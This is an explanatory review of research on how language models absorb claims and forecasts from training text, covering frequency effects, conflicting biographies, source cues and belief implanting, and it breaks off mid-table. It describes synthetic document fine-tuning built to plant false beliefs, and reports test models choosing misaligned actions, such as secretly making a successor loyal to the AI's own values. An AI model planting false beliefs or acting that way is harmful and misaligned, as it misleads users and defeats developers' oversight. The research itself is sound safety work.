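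The correlation was weak after 41 billion tokens but reached 0.95 by about 125 billion, less than a tenth of the way through training. English accuracy rose to about 80% by 209 billion tokens and barely improved after that.

Frequency is less useful for predicting whether the model will recall one particular fact. Liu and colleagues used frequency alone to predict that the model would know an English fact if at least 108 documents mentioned both parts of it. This rule was right 82% of the time, but the model knew about 80% of the English facts, so guessing "known" every time would have been almost as accurate.

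The study counts every document that mentions both France and Paris, whatever the document says about them. This hardly matters for capital cities, which few people dispute, but it could matter a lot for forecasts, because an article that calls a prediction absurd names the same event and year as an article that endorses it. The study therefore can't show whether the model learns from how often people assert a claim or merely from how often they mention it.

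In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled every person, place and organisation in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and trained models of up to a billion parameters on the result. Their largest model did better on frequent facts overall, but between one checkpoint and the next it lost 5.2% of the facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages and picked up 8% of those that appeared in ten or fewer. It was also more often right about common facts when the passages explicitly named both entities involved. If the same holds for forecasts, a model learns less from a forum comment saying "it'll be dead within a year" than from a headline that names the company.

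Repetition also makes an association harder to override. Gottesman and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and checked whether it would repeat the false answer. It did so most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training.

### When two documents disagree

Under the formula above, a model trained on two answers equally often should give them equal probability. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) tested almost exactly this case in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They invented 2,000 people and wrote a short biography of each. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography that changed either the university or the employer. For example, Niels Cavalli went to the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. These names are gibberish so that the models couldn't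 have seen them before.

Pham and colleagues then trained four existing models on the biographies and had them complete sentences about each person. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, gave the two conflicting answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. The other three models also gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities, all between 0.34 and 0.40. When the same models were trained on only one biography per person, they gave the single answer a probability between 0.60 and 0.66.

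Those averages don't by themselves show that the models kept both answers. The researchers assigned the false details at random, so a model that had firmly picked one biography for each person would pick each kind about half the time, and the averages would still be level. Other results show more clearly that the models kept both answers. Each answer was among GPT-2 XL's top two predictions in nearly 90% of runs. For 49% of the people, each answer was GPT-2 XL's top prediction for at least one of five rewordings of the prompt. In the other models, the figure was 65–69%.

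So the models hadn't resolved the conflict, and their answer often depended on how the question was worded. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, confidence in the prediction rose steadily until about layer 40, as it did in the model trained without the conflict. It then fell as the competing answer grew stronger. Pham and colleagues found no set of components that resolves such conflicts in general. Their results suggest that separate parts of the network retrieve the two answers, and that the model gives whichever one the prompt activates more strongly.

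A model trained on predictions that a bill will pass in June and predictions that it won't may behave similarly. Its answer could depend on whether the user asks when the bill will pass or what is holding it up. Unlike the biographies, though, real forecasts come with dates, outlets and writing styles that a model can use to tell them apart.

### Implanting a claim on purpose

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply a model comes to believe what it reads, as well as whether it can recall it. Their main method was *synthetic document fine-tuning*, or fine-tuning a model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. They tested 24 claims at four levels of plausibility.

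| Level | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's President Assad failed in December 2024 |

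For each claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then listed types of document, such as news stories and textbook chapters, wrote documents of each type, and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens each, for a total of about 20 million tokens. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model they were training wouldn't keep raising the subject in unrelated conversations. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, usually with one claim at a time.

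They compared this with two methods that take less compute. In one, they asserted the claim in the prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 versions. In the other, they edited the weights directly at the place that seems to hold the original fact.

One of the three groups of belief tests checked *generality*, which is whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. After training on the claim that professionals bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Fine-tuned models used their implanted claims in tasks like these, except for some of the egregious claims. Models that had the claim in the prompt also used it, but editing the weights directly mostly failed to produce this effect.

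*Robustness* tests challenge the belief. The researchers told the model that somebody had just trained it on something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also had it look for errors in a text that stated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The model tended to abandon claims it had been given in the prompt but kept most of those it had learned through fine-tuning. In August 2022, for instance, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. A model trained on the opposite result and then warned about its training still replied that "according to verified information" the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

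Finally, the researchers examined *internal representations* with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using the numbers inside the model. Standard probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, which Slocum and colleagues trained to detect implanted falsehoods in a smaller model, detected most of the implanted claims, but it missed three of the five about events before the cutoff and all five about events after it.

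Models believed some of the egregious claims only in certain contexts. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could point out that the law was false when asked to criticise a text about it. Thinking for longer didn't help much with any kind of claim. A model built for step-by-step reasoning switched between the implanted claim and the true one in at most 10% of cases. Larger models believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

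### What made the claims stick

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents to find out how much text it takes to instill a belief. Models usually came to believe a claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The study tested no sizes in between, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. Egregious claims needed more documents.

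With the total amount of training held constant, the researchers could repeat a much smaller set of documents many times without weakening belief in the more plausible claims. But for one egregious claim, about a supposed custom among programmers, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%. In the takeover rumour example, nine columnists who copy a tenth add no evidence, but their columns would still add to what a model learns.

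The researchers also had a language model improve a set of poor documents one feature at a time. The documents were full of inconsistencies, vague references and placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making them agree with the underlying story strengthened belief considerably, as did making them restate the claim clearly and directly. Making them more realistic had much less effect. The apparent credibility of the sources made little difference, and a warning that the text was false had little effect on belief in the more plausible claims.

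The researchers tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different instructions they used to generate them. Variety made little difference when they asked about the claim directly, but it made a large difference on indirect tasks, such as estimating the bakery's budget. A model trained on thousands of paraphrases of one passage can repeat the claim, but it seems to need different kinds of document to reason from it.

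A popular forecast has most of these features. People state it flatly, they agree on its content, and it appears in news stories, company plans, fiction and jokes. But a forecast that one person posts once appears in far fewer than 2,000 documents.

These numbers don't transfer directly to pretraining, though. In the experiments, half of the documents were about a single claim, and the model was trained on them last. In a web corpus, a few thousand documents about one forecast are scattered among billions of others, some of which contradict it. The experimental documents also contained invented studies, mechanisms and expert opinions, so the results show the effect of a claim backed by bad reasons, which may differ from the effect of a claim given without any.

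Fine-tuning can also teach a model to believe claims that weren't in its training data. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* normally implants chosen claims, but *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a version that trains a model to accept any false fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. On facts outside the training set, the original model showed belief 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. There was almost no sign that the model internally marked the tagged facts as false.

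### Events after the cutoff

The five claims about events after the cutoff are the closest that these experiments come to predictions. Llama 3.3's training text ends in December 2023, and the events date from December 2024 to June 2025. Besides the failed uprising in Syria, they include the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, a new quantum theory of gravity, attacks on state lawmakers in Minnesota, and President Trump's abandonment of his "Liberation Day" tariffs within days. (The Minnesota attacks really happened, so not everything on the list is false. From the model's position in 2023, this makes no difference.)

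These claims were about events that hadn't happened when the earlier text was written, so nothing in that text contradicted them. A model that reads a forecast before the outcome is known is in the same situation. Training instilled these claims easily, and the strict probe couldn't distinguish any of them from real knowledge.

But the claims were plausible to begin with. Slocum and colleagues mostly looked for surprising news and implanted the version in which the surprise hadn't occurred. A reader in 2023 without further information would also have thought that version more likely. On the indirect tests, even the model without the extra training often gave answers that fitted the claims, so its high scores after training reflect a smaller change than the same scores would for Roman concrete. On most tests, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained around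 60% of the variation in how well the implanting worked across all 24 claims.

Refusals may be more informative. When the researchers asked about these events directly, the original model declined to answer about half the time because the event was after its cutoff. After fine-tuning, it declined only 20% of the time. The published scores leave out refusals, so they miss cases where the model went from saying it couldn't know to giving an answer.

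The documents were also written as reports. They described the uprising as having failed, whereas a forecast would have described it as going to fail. A model might learn from a forecast only that people expected the uprising to fail. The experiments therefore show that a model will accept an unverifiable claim about a time after its cutoff when thousands of documents present it as settled, but not how strong the effect would be if the documents used the future tense.

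### Scattered errors and shared errors

If training copied frequencies exactly, truth would have no advantage over an equally common falsehood. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether truth has such an advantage. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the corpus and coherent in another, where a single false rule produced all the wrong answers to problems of a given type.

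The usual way to measure a model's preference for truth is to check whether it gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. This is misleading when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 50% to the correct answer and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten wrong ones. It has no preference for truth over falsehood, but it would pass every such comparison because each wrong answer gets only 5%.

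Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the errors together:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error 1) + P(error 2) + …]

A model that merely copies the frequencies in the corpus scores exactly 50%, however many errors are possible.

| Model size (parameters) | Share for correct answers, random errors | Share for correct answers, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
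| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest of these models gave correct answers a share of the probability 9 points above chance. The share would have been 77.6% if measured against only the one error in the corpus, and the model gave the correct answer the higher probability in 87.4% of pairs. Both of these measures overstate the advantage three- to fourfold. Smaller models put probability on answers that never appeared in the corpus, and the formula counts those answers as errors, so their low scores don't mean that they gave the errors in the corpus more probability than correct answers.

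Correct answers had no advantage over a coherent false rule at any size. The scores slightly below 50% arose mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. When both solutions had the same length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Krestnikov ran two experiments to show that models filter out complicated falsehoods and keep simple ones, but both failed to show this. When he used two false rules instead of one, the success rate in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, but the share of correct answers stayed at 48%, so the rise came from splitting the errors between two rules. Giving a single false rule more constants to memorise didn't raise the share either. Correct answers even gained ground against one simple false rule, reaching a 55.6% share in the largest model. That rule made only the first multiplication wrong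 and left the rest of the solution correct, and Krestnikov has no full explanation for the result.

Another experiment kept the same set of possible errors and changed only how errors were chosen from it for the corpus. In models of 418 million to three billion parameters, correct answers had a share about 5 points above the 50% baseline. Their share fell to about 7 points below the baseline when the choice of error followed a pattern that the model could learn. The correct answer was still more probable than the chosen error on its own. So predictability matters, though Krestnikov hasn't established exactly which kind.

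A fashionable forecast probably resembles a coherent rule more than random errors. If a thousand people guess independently when driverless taxis will reach their city, their mistakes scatter over many years. If they have all read the same consultant's report, they all name the same year, and a model can predict that year from the topic alone. The banks that expected a recession in 2023 made this kind of shared mistake. By analogy, training would do little to filter out mistakes that forecasters share.

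That is an inference, and the analogy has an important limit. Every problem in the mathematics corpus had a correct solution that a model could learn to work out, but no document written before an event can report its outcome. Even when the guesses differ, the model may have no true answer to converge on and may simply learn their spread. That would still be better than learning the single year stated confidently in the consultant's report, since the spread at least shows that people disagree. Once the event has happened, later documents can supply the correct answer, but the old forecasts stay in the corpus.

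### Predictions that come true because a model learns them

Some predictions come true because they were made. The sociologist Robert Merton, who described this kind of *self-fulfilling prophecy* in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it will fail and withdraw their money. Predictions about how AI systems will behave could work the same way, because AI systems train on them.

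When a user talks to a chatbot, the underlying model continues a text in which an AI assistant speaks next. If the model learned from its training text that AI assistants deceive people, a deceptive reply is a likely continuation. A model that has had only pretraining acts as an AI assistant by predicting what one would do.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, which described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and *misaligned* AI systems, which pursued aims their developers didn't want, for the other.

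The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is asked to design its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own values. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. They wrote no documents for the rest.

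| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the extra documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| With extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra text about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations that the documents hadn't covered. The extra text about misaligned AI added only six points, and none in the other situations. Each model took about 20,000 hours to train on a high-end chip, and the error bars reflect different ways of wording the questions, not repeated training runs. The six-point increase could therefore be partly luck, but luck is very unlikely to explain the fall from 45% to 9%.

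After pretraining, chatbots get further training to make them helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, then tested them with a prompt that asked for good behaviour. The model pretrained on ordinary web text now made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given extra text about aligned AI. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25. The model given extra text about misaligned AI behaved better than the one with ordinary text, perhaps because learning the bad behaviour early made it easier for later training to target. Other ways of adding such text caused lasting harm, so the order and timing seem to matter.

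This is good evidence that text about AI shapes how AI behaves, but weaker evidence about forecasts in particular. The added documents included research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film plots. They described what an AI did and why it rejected the alternative, and few would count as bare predictions. The filter was even broader, since it removed general discussion of AI as well as text about villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It is unknown how much of the 14-point improvement from filtering came from removing forecasts.

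When predictions affect behaviour, accuracy is not enough to decide whether a model should believe them. Suppose a model that expects AI assistants to misbehave in a share b of cases will itself misbehave in a share f(b). Its expectation is accurate whenever f(b) = b, which may be true for more than one value of b. A model that expects 5% and misbehaves 5% of the time is as well calibrated about itself as one that expects 45% and misbehaves 45% of the time. A model that expected misbehaviour every time and always misbehaved would get a better Brier score than either. Nobody has measured f, but the example shows why a developer might choose training text about AI for its effects as well as its truth.

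A model can also acquire a belief about itself from text that rarely states it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, fine-tuned ten models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote each set from the point of view of someone with a particular belief, such as the belief that they are incapable. Words naming the belief occurred in at most 1.2% of the reactions. On a questionnaire about other aspects of thinking, with six answers per question, the models chose the answer that fitted the belief 31–41% of the time, up from 17%. When asked factual questions they could answer, models trained on an incapable person's reactions also said "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on a capable person's.

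Attributing the reactions to somebody else reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the questionnaire shift was 22 points when the model gave the reactions as its own and 16.5 points when the text reported them as the thoughts of a person called Sam. Wu and colleagues studied beliefs about the self, and the effect may be different for forecasts. But a page saying that experts expect AI systems to deceive their makers also reports somebody else's thoughts, and a model trained on it may come to expect the deception too, as well as learning that experts expect it.

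## Whether models learn to discount weak sources during training

In small experiments, language models have learned during ordinary training to give less weight to sources that have been unreliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that if a marker in the training text has gone with reliable statements, the model later learns more from new statements that carry it. They call this effect, which arises from next-token prediction alone, *implicit meta-learning*.

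A *source cue* is anything in or around a text that indicates how reliable it is, such as an outlet's name or a warning label. If models can also learn to treat a lack of reasons as a source cue, they might discount unsupported predictions without help from their developers.

### Two tags and 4,000 famous people

The researchers fine-tuned the language model Pythia 2.8B on facts about 4,000 famous people, and replaced most of the names with meaningless aliases. In the first stage, 2,000 of the aliases came with a definition that began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. If "qwerty" is a tag, then "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that xyz is Cleopatra. Other training texts were questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living (queen).

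For 1,000 aliases, the definition had the first tag and agreed with the answers, while for the other 1,000 it had the second tag and was wrong. For example, a wrong definition might equate abc with Socrates when the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom. The definitions and questions were separate texts, so the model could benefit from a correct definition only by connecting it to questions elsewhere in the training data.

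In the second stage, the researchers introduced new aliases for other people, 320 with each tag, and trained the model on the definitions alone. All the definitions were correct, whatever their tag. Because this training text contained no questions, the model gained nothing by treating the tags differently. The researchers then tested it on six questions about each person, on topics such as occupation, nationality and date of birth.

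The model did better on the aliases whose tag had been reliable in the first stage. The gap was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with new random aliases and tags. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model was less accurate overall but the gap was wider.

The training loss was nearly the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to reproduce the distrusted definitions as well as the trusted ones, but it used them less when answering questions. A model that treated unsupported predictions this way would know that people predict X but would not conclude that X will happen.

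This account doesn't easily explain how the model handled a new tag. The researchers defined another 320 aliases with a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked for the names directly, the model did better on these aliases than on those with the reliable tag. They have no explanation, and the reliable tag did better when they merged the two stages into one. If the two-stage result is general, models may learn to discount bad sources without learning to give more weight to good ones. They would then give an unknown forecaster's predictions at least as much weight as those of a forecaster with an excellent record.

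### How reliable the tag has to be

No real source is always right or always wrong, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried less reliable tags. A share α of the first tag's definitions were right, and the same share of the second tag's definitions were wrong. At α = 0.5 the tags carried no information, and the model didn't distinguish between them. As α rose, the model treated them more differently. At α = 0.95, it absorbed the first tag's few wrong definitions more than the second tag's few right ones, even though answers in the training text contradicted the wrong ones and supported the right ones. A model could therefore absorb the mistakes of a source that is usually right.

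The effect became noticeable in Pythia models with about a billion parameters and grew stronger in larger ones, perhaps partly because small models have learned too little about the people. It also appeared in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 7B. The evidence from T5-3B, which has a different architecture, is mixed. With two-stage training, the gap was clear on the facts about famous people but absent on questions about books and films. When the researchers merged the stages, a gap seemed to appear, but accuracy was falling at the time, so the result is hard to interpret. They also found a weak effect in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and another in a network that classifies images, so the effect doesn't seem to require pretraining or language.

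Word order also mattered, and the gap was clear only when the definition ended with the person's name. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which explains why the gap disappeared when the name came before the alias. When the order was alias, name, tag, the gap vanished on direct questions about the name and shrank on the others. The same failure doesn't explain this result, which probably occurred because the model had not yet reached the tag when it trained on the person's name.

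### How a tag could change what a model learns

Training on a text moves the model's weights in a direction given by the *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Let g_d be the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a question and answer about the same alias. If training takes a small step of size η on the definition, the loss on the question changes by about

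−η × (g_d · g_q)

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, learning the definition also makes the right answer more probable. If it is near zero, the model can memorise the definition while its answers stay the same.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage leaves the model with weights at which these gradients line up better for the reliable tag. They found this pattern when they compared the gradients for the second-stage aliases before the model had trained on them. The cause of the alignment is less clear. Earlier theoretical work suggests that training on small random batches favours weights at which the gradients for different batches agree, and that this tendency weakens as the batches get larger. The gap between the tags did shrink with larger batches, and nearly disappeared when one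 batch held almost the whole dataset. But by then the model was doing worse at everything, so the test is inconclusive.

Alternatively, the model might store the two kinds of definition in slightly different places and learn to retrieve only the reliable kind. To test this, the researchers used probes to predict, from the model's internal activity during a question, which tag the alias's definition had carried. The probes did no better than guessing with the standard word order, but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The model therefore seems unlikely to check the tag when it answers, although it might still search only where it stores reliable definitions and find nothing useful there for the other aliases.

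If a model discounts weak sources mostly during training, it may keep no record of why it gives a claim little weight. Asking it whether the claim came from a bad source would then reveal little.

### Style and agreement with the majority

Web pages don't come with random tags. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which presents a benchmark of media literacy for language models, argues that if models learn to tell sources apart at all during pretraining, they must rely mainly on superficial features of style.

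Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that style alone can lead a model to prefer one claim over another. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of details, including a date of birth and an employer. Five short biographies in one style stated the first set, and five in another style stated the second. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on all the biographies, they counted how often the model gave a higher probability to the details from each style.

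The model preferred details from newspaper-style biographies to those from novel-style ones in 63.9% of cases, newspapers to social media in 60.7%, and good spelling to poor spelling in 59.5%. It had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. The results varied a lot by type of detail. For example, the model preferred newspapers to novels on 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers. The preference for newspapers was just as large when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't merely matching their style. In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media increased with model size and reached 77% at 6.9 billion parameters.

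Li and colleagues thought such preferences arise because newspapers agree with the rest of the training text more often than novels do. To test this, they attributed biographies to invented newspapers from two groups. For some of the people described, they added biographies without any source, most of which supported the first group's version. For the others, the training text contained only one biography from each group.

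When the additional biographies supported the two groups of sources equally, the model showed no preference between them on people whose details couldn't be checked. As the balance tipped towards one group, the model increasingly favoured that group's claims about those people too. This happened even when the only difference between the sources was whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. Equal support for newspapers and novels also erased the preference for newspapers that the model had learned in pretraining, and a ratio of nine to one in favour of novels reversed it.

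This is the closest later support for implicit meta-learning, though it too comes from fine-tuning on artificial biographies. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) mentions a similar 2023 finding by Berglund and colleagues and explains both findings as a form of inference. In this explanation, a source's statements imply that certain other texts should appear, and the model weights the source by whether they do.

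In these experiments, the model relied more on sources that agreed with the rest of its training data, and it had no independent information about which sources were accurate. Because the rest of the data can also be wrong, Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a source could look reliable by agreeing with common misunderstandings or conspiracy theories.

### Famous names and warning labels

Experiments by Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that models do not learn to discount weak sources. They taught a model false claims by fine-tuning it on 40,000 documents per claim, then varied how credible the documents looked. In one version, they replaced the fictional people and institutions with well-known, credible ones. In others, they used believable fictional ones or removed all names and affiliations. None of these changes affected how strongly the model believed the claims.

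Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on some tests. The preference for formal text that Li and colleagues found could explain this. But the rewriting also made the documents more generic, and the drop was largest on a test itself full of technical language, so the cause is uncertain.

The researchers next put warnings at the top of every document. One stated that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one also summarised the claim and pointed out which parts were false. The researchers also labelled the documents as fakes from "Makebelievistan". All of these reduced belief in egregious claims, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones.

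When asked, the model easily identified the warnings and concluded that the documents were false. Even without warnings, it rated the documents for many of the claims as obviously machine-written, yet it still came to believe what they said. Evidently, a model can recognise that a document is unreliable without learning less from it.

Only one approach prevented belief in every kind of claim. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, and began each conversation with an instruction saying that the claims were false but that the model must pretend they were true. When tested without the instruction, the model did not believe the claims. Neither the conversational format nor the instruction was enough alone. After training on conversations with only a warning, the model still believed the plausible claims. Adding the instruction to documents prevented belief in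 the egregious claims but only weakened belief in the others.

Slocum and colleagues think the model associated what it learned with a role it was playing and did not change its ordinary beliefs. A simpler explanation might be that the instruction already made the false answers probable, so training had little to change. This can't be the full explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the claim and should have made the text more predictable too.

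Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found a related difference when they trained models on 12 false claims. They prepared some of the training answers under an instruction to assert the claim and never admit that it was false, and others under a description of a world in which it was true. They removed the instruction and the description before training. The model trained on the first kind of answer kept more belief in the truth than the model trained on the second, but for 11 of the 12 claims it also gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training a model to repeat things it doesn't believe may therefore worsen its behavior beyond the claims themselves.

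Ordinary web pages rarely include instructions to pretend. A label such as "opinion" above a forecast is more like one of the warnings, which did little to make models discount plausible claims.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in whether the cue had a history, how many documents repeated the claim, and whether anything contradicted it.

| Experiment | Source cue | Had the cue predicted anything in earlier or other training text? | Texts per claim | Effect on belief |
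|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Random tag | Yes, whether definitions were right | 1 | Small but significant |
| Li and colleagues, invented newspapers | Name or volume number | Yes, agreement with other biographies | 1 from each source | Grew with the share of agreement |
| Li and colleagues, writing style | Newspaper, novel and so on | Probably, in pretraining | 5 in each style | Preference of up to 64% in Llama 2 7B |
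| Slocum and colleagues, names | Famous, fictional or none | Possibly, in pretraining | 40,000 | No clear difference |
| Slocum and colleagues, warnings | Statement that the text is false | Probably not | 40,000 | Mainly on egregious claims |

A cue's influence on a model seems to depend on what the cue predicted in earlier training. Random tags and invented newspapers had influence only when they were predictive. The warnings had a clear meaning in English, but there is no reason to think the model had seen many documents that carried them and were contradicted elsewhere. Researchers who want models to believe false claims already guard against this kind of learning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes adding true facts to the training data so that the tag around each fact wouldn't become a sign of falsehood.

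A source's past reliability can't explain everything, because a famous university has presumably been more reliable than an unknown one throughout pretraining, and its name still didn't help. Li and colleagues found a modest preference even when two styles competed on equal terms. In the experiments with famous names, all the documents agreed, and a slight preference for one source may have no visible effect when no other source contradicts the claim.

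The warnings reduced belief mainly where the model already had strong evidence against the claim. It had read a lot of physics before it encountered the inverse cube law, but it had no way to check whether an uprising after its cutoff had failed. If this explanation is right, a warning works only when it points to a conflict the model can find for itself. Krestnikov found something similar in experiments without source cues, where correct answers had an advantage over random errors but usually not over a consistent false rule.

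But the number of documents could produce the same pattern. Suppose a warning removed 90% of what the model learned from each document. The 40,000 documents would still teach it as much as 4,000 documents without warnings. Going by the thresholds in the main experiments, that might be enough to teach it a plausible claim. Egregious claims need more documents, so 4,000 might be too few. In that case, the model would be discounting every warned document heavily, but the experiment would show this only for the egregious claims.

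Repeating the experiment with about 2,000 documents per claim could separate these two explanations. If the warnings then reduced belief in plausible claims as well, the original number of documents had probably hidden their effect. If they still had no effect on those claims, the model's ability to check the claim would be the better explanation. For now, the evidence fits either a weak discount that repetition can overwhelm or no discount at all for claims the model can't check. A widely repeated forecast would influence the model's beliefs in both cases, but a forecast posted once would do so only in the second.

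### Whether missing reasons could become a cue

Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can learn to discount predictions because they lack reasons. The rest of this section is inference from the experiments above.

A model could learn that one kind of forecast fails more often than another only if its training text included outcomes as well as forecasts. The outcomes wouldn't have to come after the forecasts in training, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues found an equally strong effect on their main questions when they mixed their two training stages together. But the model would have to connect each forecast with its outcome. The aliases in their study made this easy because exactly the same string appeared in the definition and the questions. A forum comment that a company will be "dead within a year" may share no words with the later report of its bankruptcy, and a forecast without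 a deadline has no outcome to connect to.

Even with perfect records, the presence of reasons might be a weak cue. Suppose that 55% of reasoned forecasts came true and 45% of bare ones did. If we treat reasons as the reliable tag, α is 0.55, close to the value at which the model ignored the tags. These figures are invented, but the studies of human forecasters give no grounds for assuming that the real difference is much larger.

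Too much text about outcomes could also keep a model from learning which sources to trust. In the number-puzzle version of the experiment, the model answered almost perfectly when it was given more questions about each alias, and correct definitions then made no difference. Similarly, a model can learn an election result from the thousands of articles that report it. Earlier forecasts then add little, so learning which forecasters to trust would help the model little.

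The outcomes that do appear in training text will often be a biased sample. If somebody predicts that a bank will fail in March and it does, journalists will write about the failure and perhaps about the person who foresaw it. If the bank survives, few people will write about that. The text would then confirm many of the correct predictions of disaster but contradict few of the incorrect ones, so a model trained on it might learn to treat people who predict disasters as reliable.

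Before the outcome is known, the model can still compare forecasts with one another. The experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that it would come to favour sources that agree with the majority. This rule works well for capital cities, but for forecasts it would give more weight to the banks that all expected a recession in 2023 than to the economist who didn't, at least until the later reports outnumbered the forecasts.

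Word order is also a problem. In "The bank will fail by June", the model trains on "June" before the text shows whether a reason follows, so a missing reason comes too late to affect what the model learns from that word, just as a tag at the end of a definition had little or no effect. A model could use an argument that comes before the prediction. It could also use the kind of page on which people tend to make predictions without arguments, but it would then be learning more about kinds of page and styles of writing than about reasons.

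Formal style and correct spelling can be misleading signs of reliability. A headline that says a merger will close by autumn is formal and correctly spelled but gives no reasons. A forum user who explains at length why the regulator will block the merger may write casually and misspell many words. Based on the preferences that Li and colleagues measured, the model would be more likely to favor the headline.

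## How models weigh unsupported claims they read in a prompt

A model can take into account that a prediction in a prompt has no reason attached, because it processes the whole prompt before answering. In training, the missing reason comes too late to affect how the model learns from the prediction. If a prompt contains the claim "The bank will fail by June", the model can detect that no argument follows, and there may be a note at the bottom saying that the author profits if the bank's shares fall. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them consider who is making the claim and why.

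Psychologists use the term *epistemic vigilance* for the capacity to monitor other people's reliability and motives, and *Under the Influence* (2026) applies the term to language models. Recent experiments suggest that models have learned a good deal about which sources to trust, but whether they use it depends on what else is in the prompt.

### Two sources that disagree

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models on pairs of tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose the right version. One table might come from the civil registry of an invented town and the other from a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505. They measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of each answer, and showed every pair in both orders. The models couldn't have known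 the facts or the sources, so they could judge only by the type of source.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven preferred both governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and governments ranked first overall. The models also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models usually picked one of the two versions anyway, although the prompt gave no way to tell which was right.

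### Copies and witnesses

Schuster and colleagues then set a government's table against one from social media, and added support for the social media version in three ways.

| Added support for the social media version | Average shift in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| A second copy of the table, from a different user | 34 points |
| A second copy of the table, from the same user | 30 points |
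| The second user's name, added to the existing table | 6 points |

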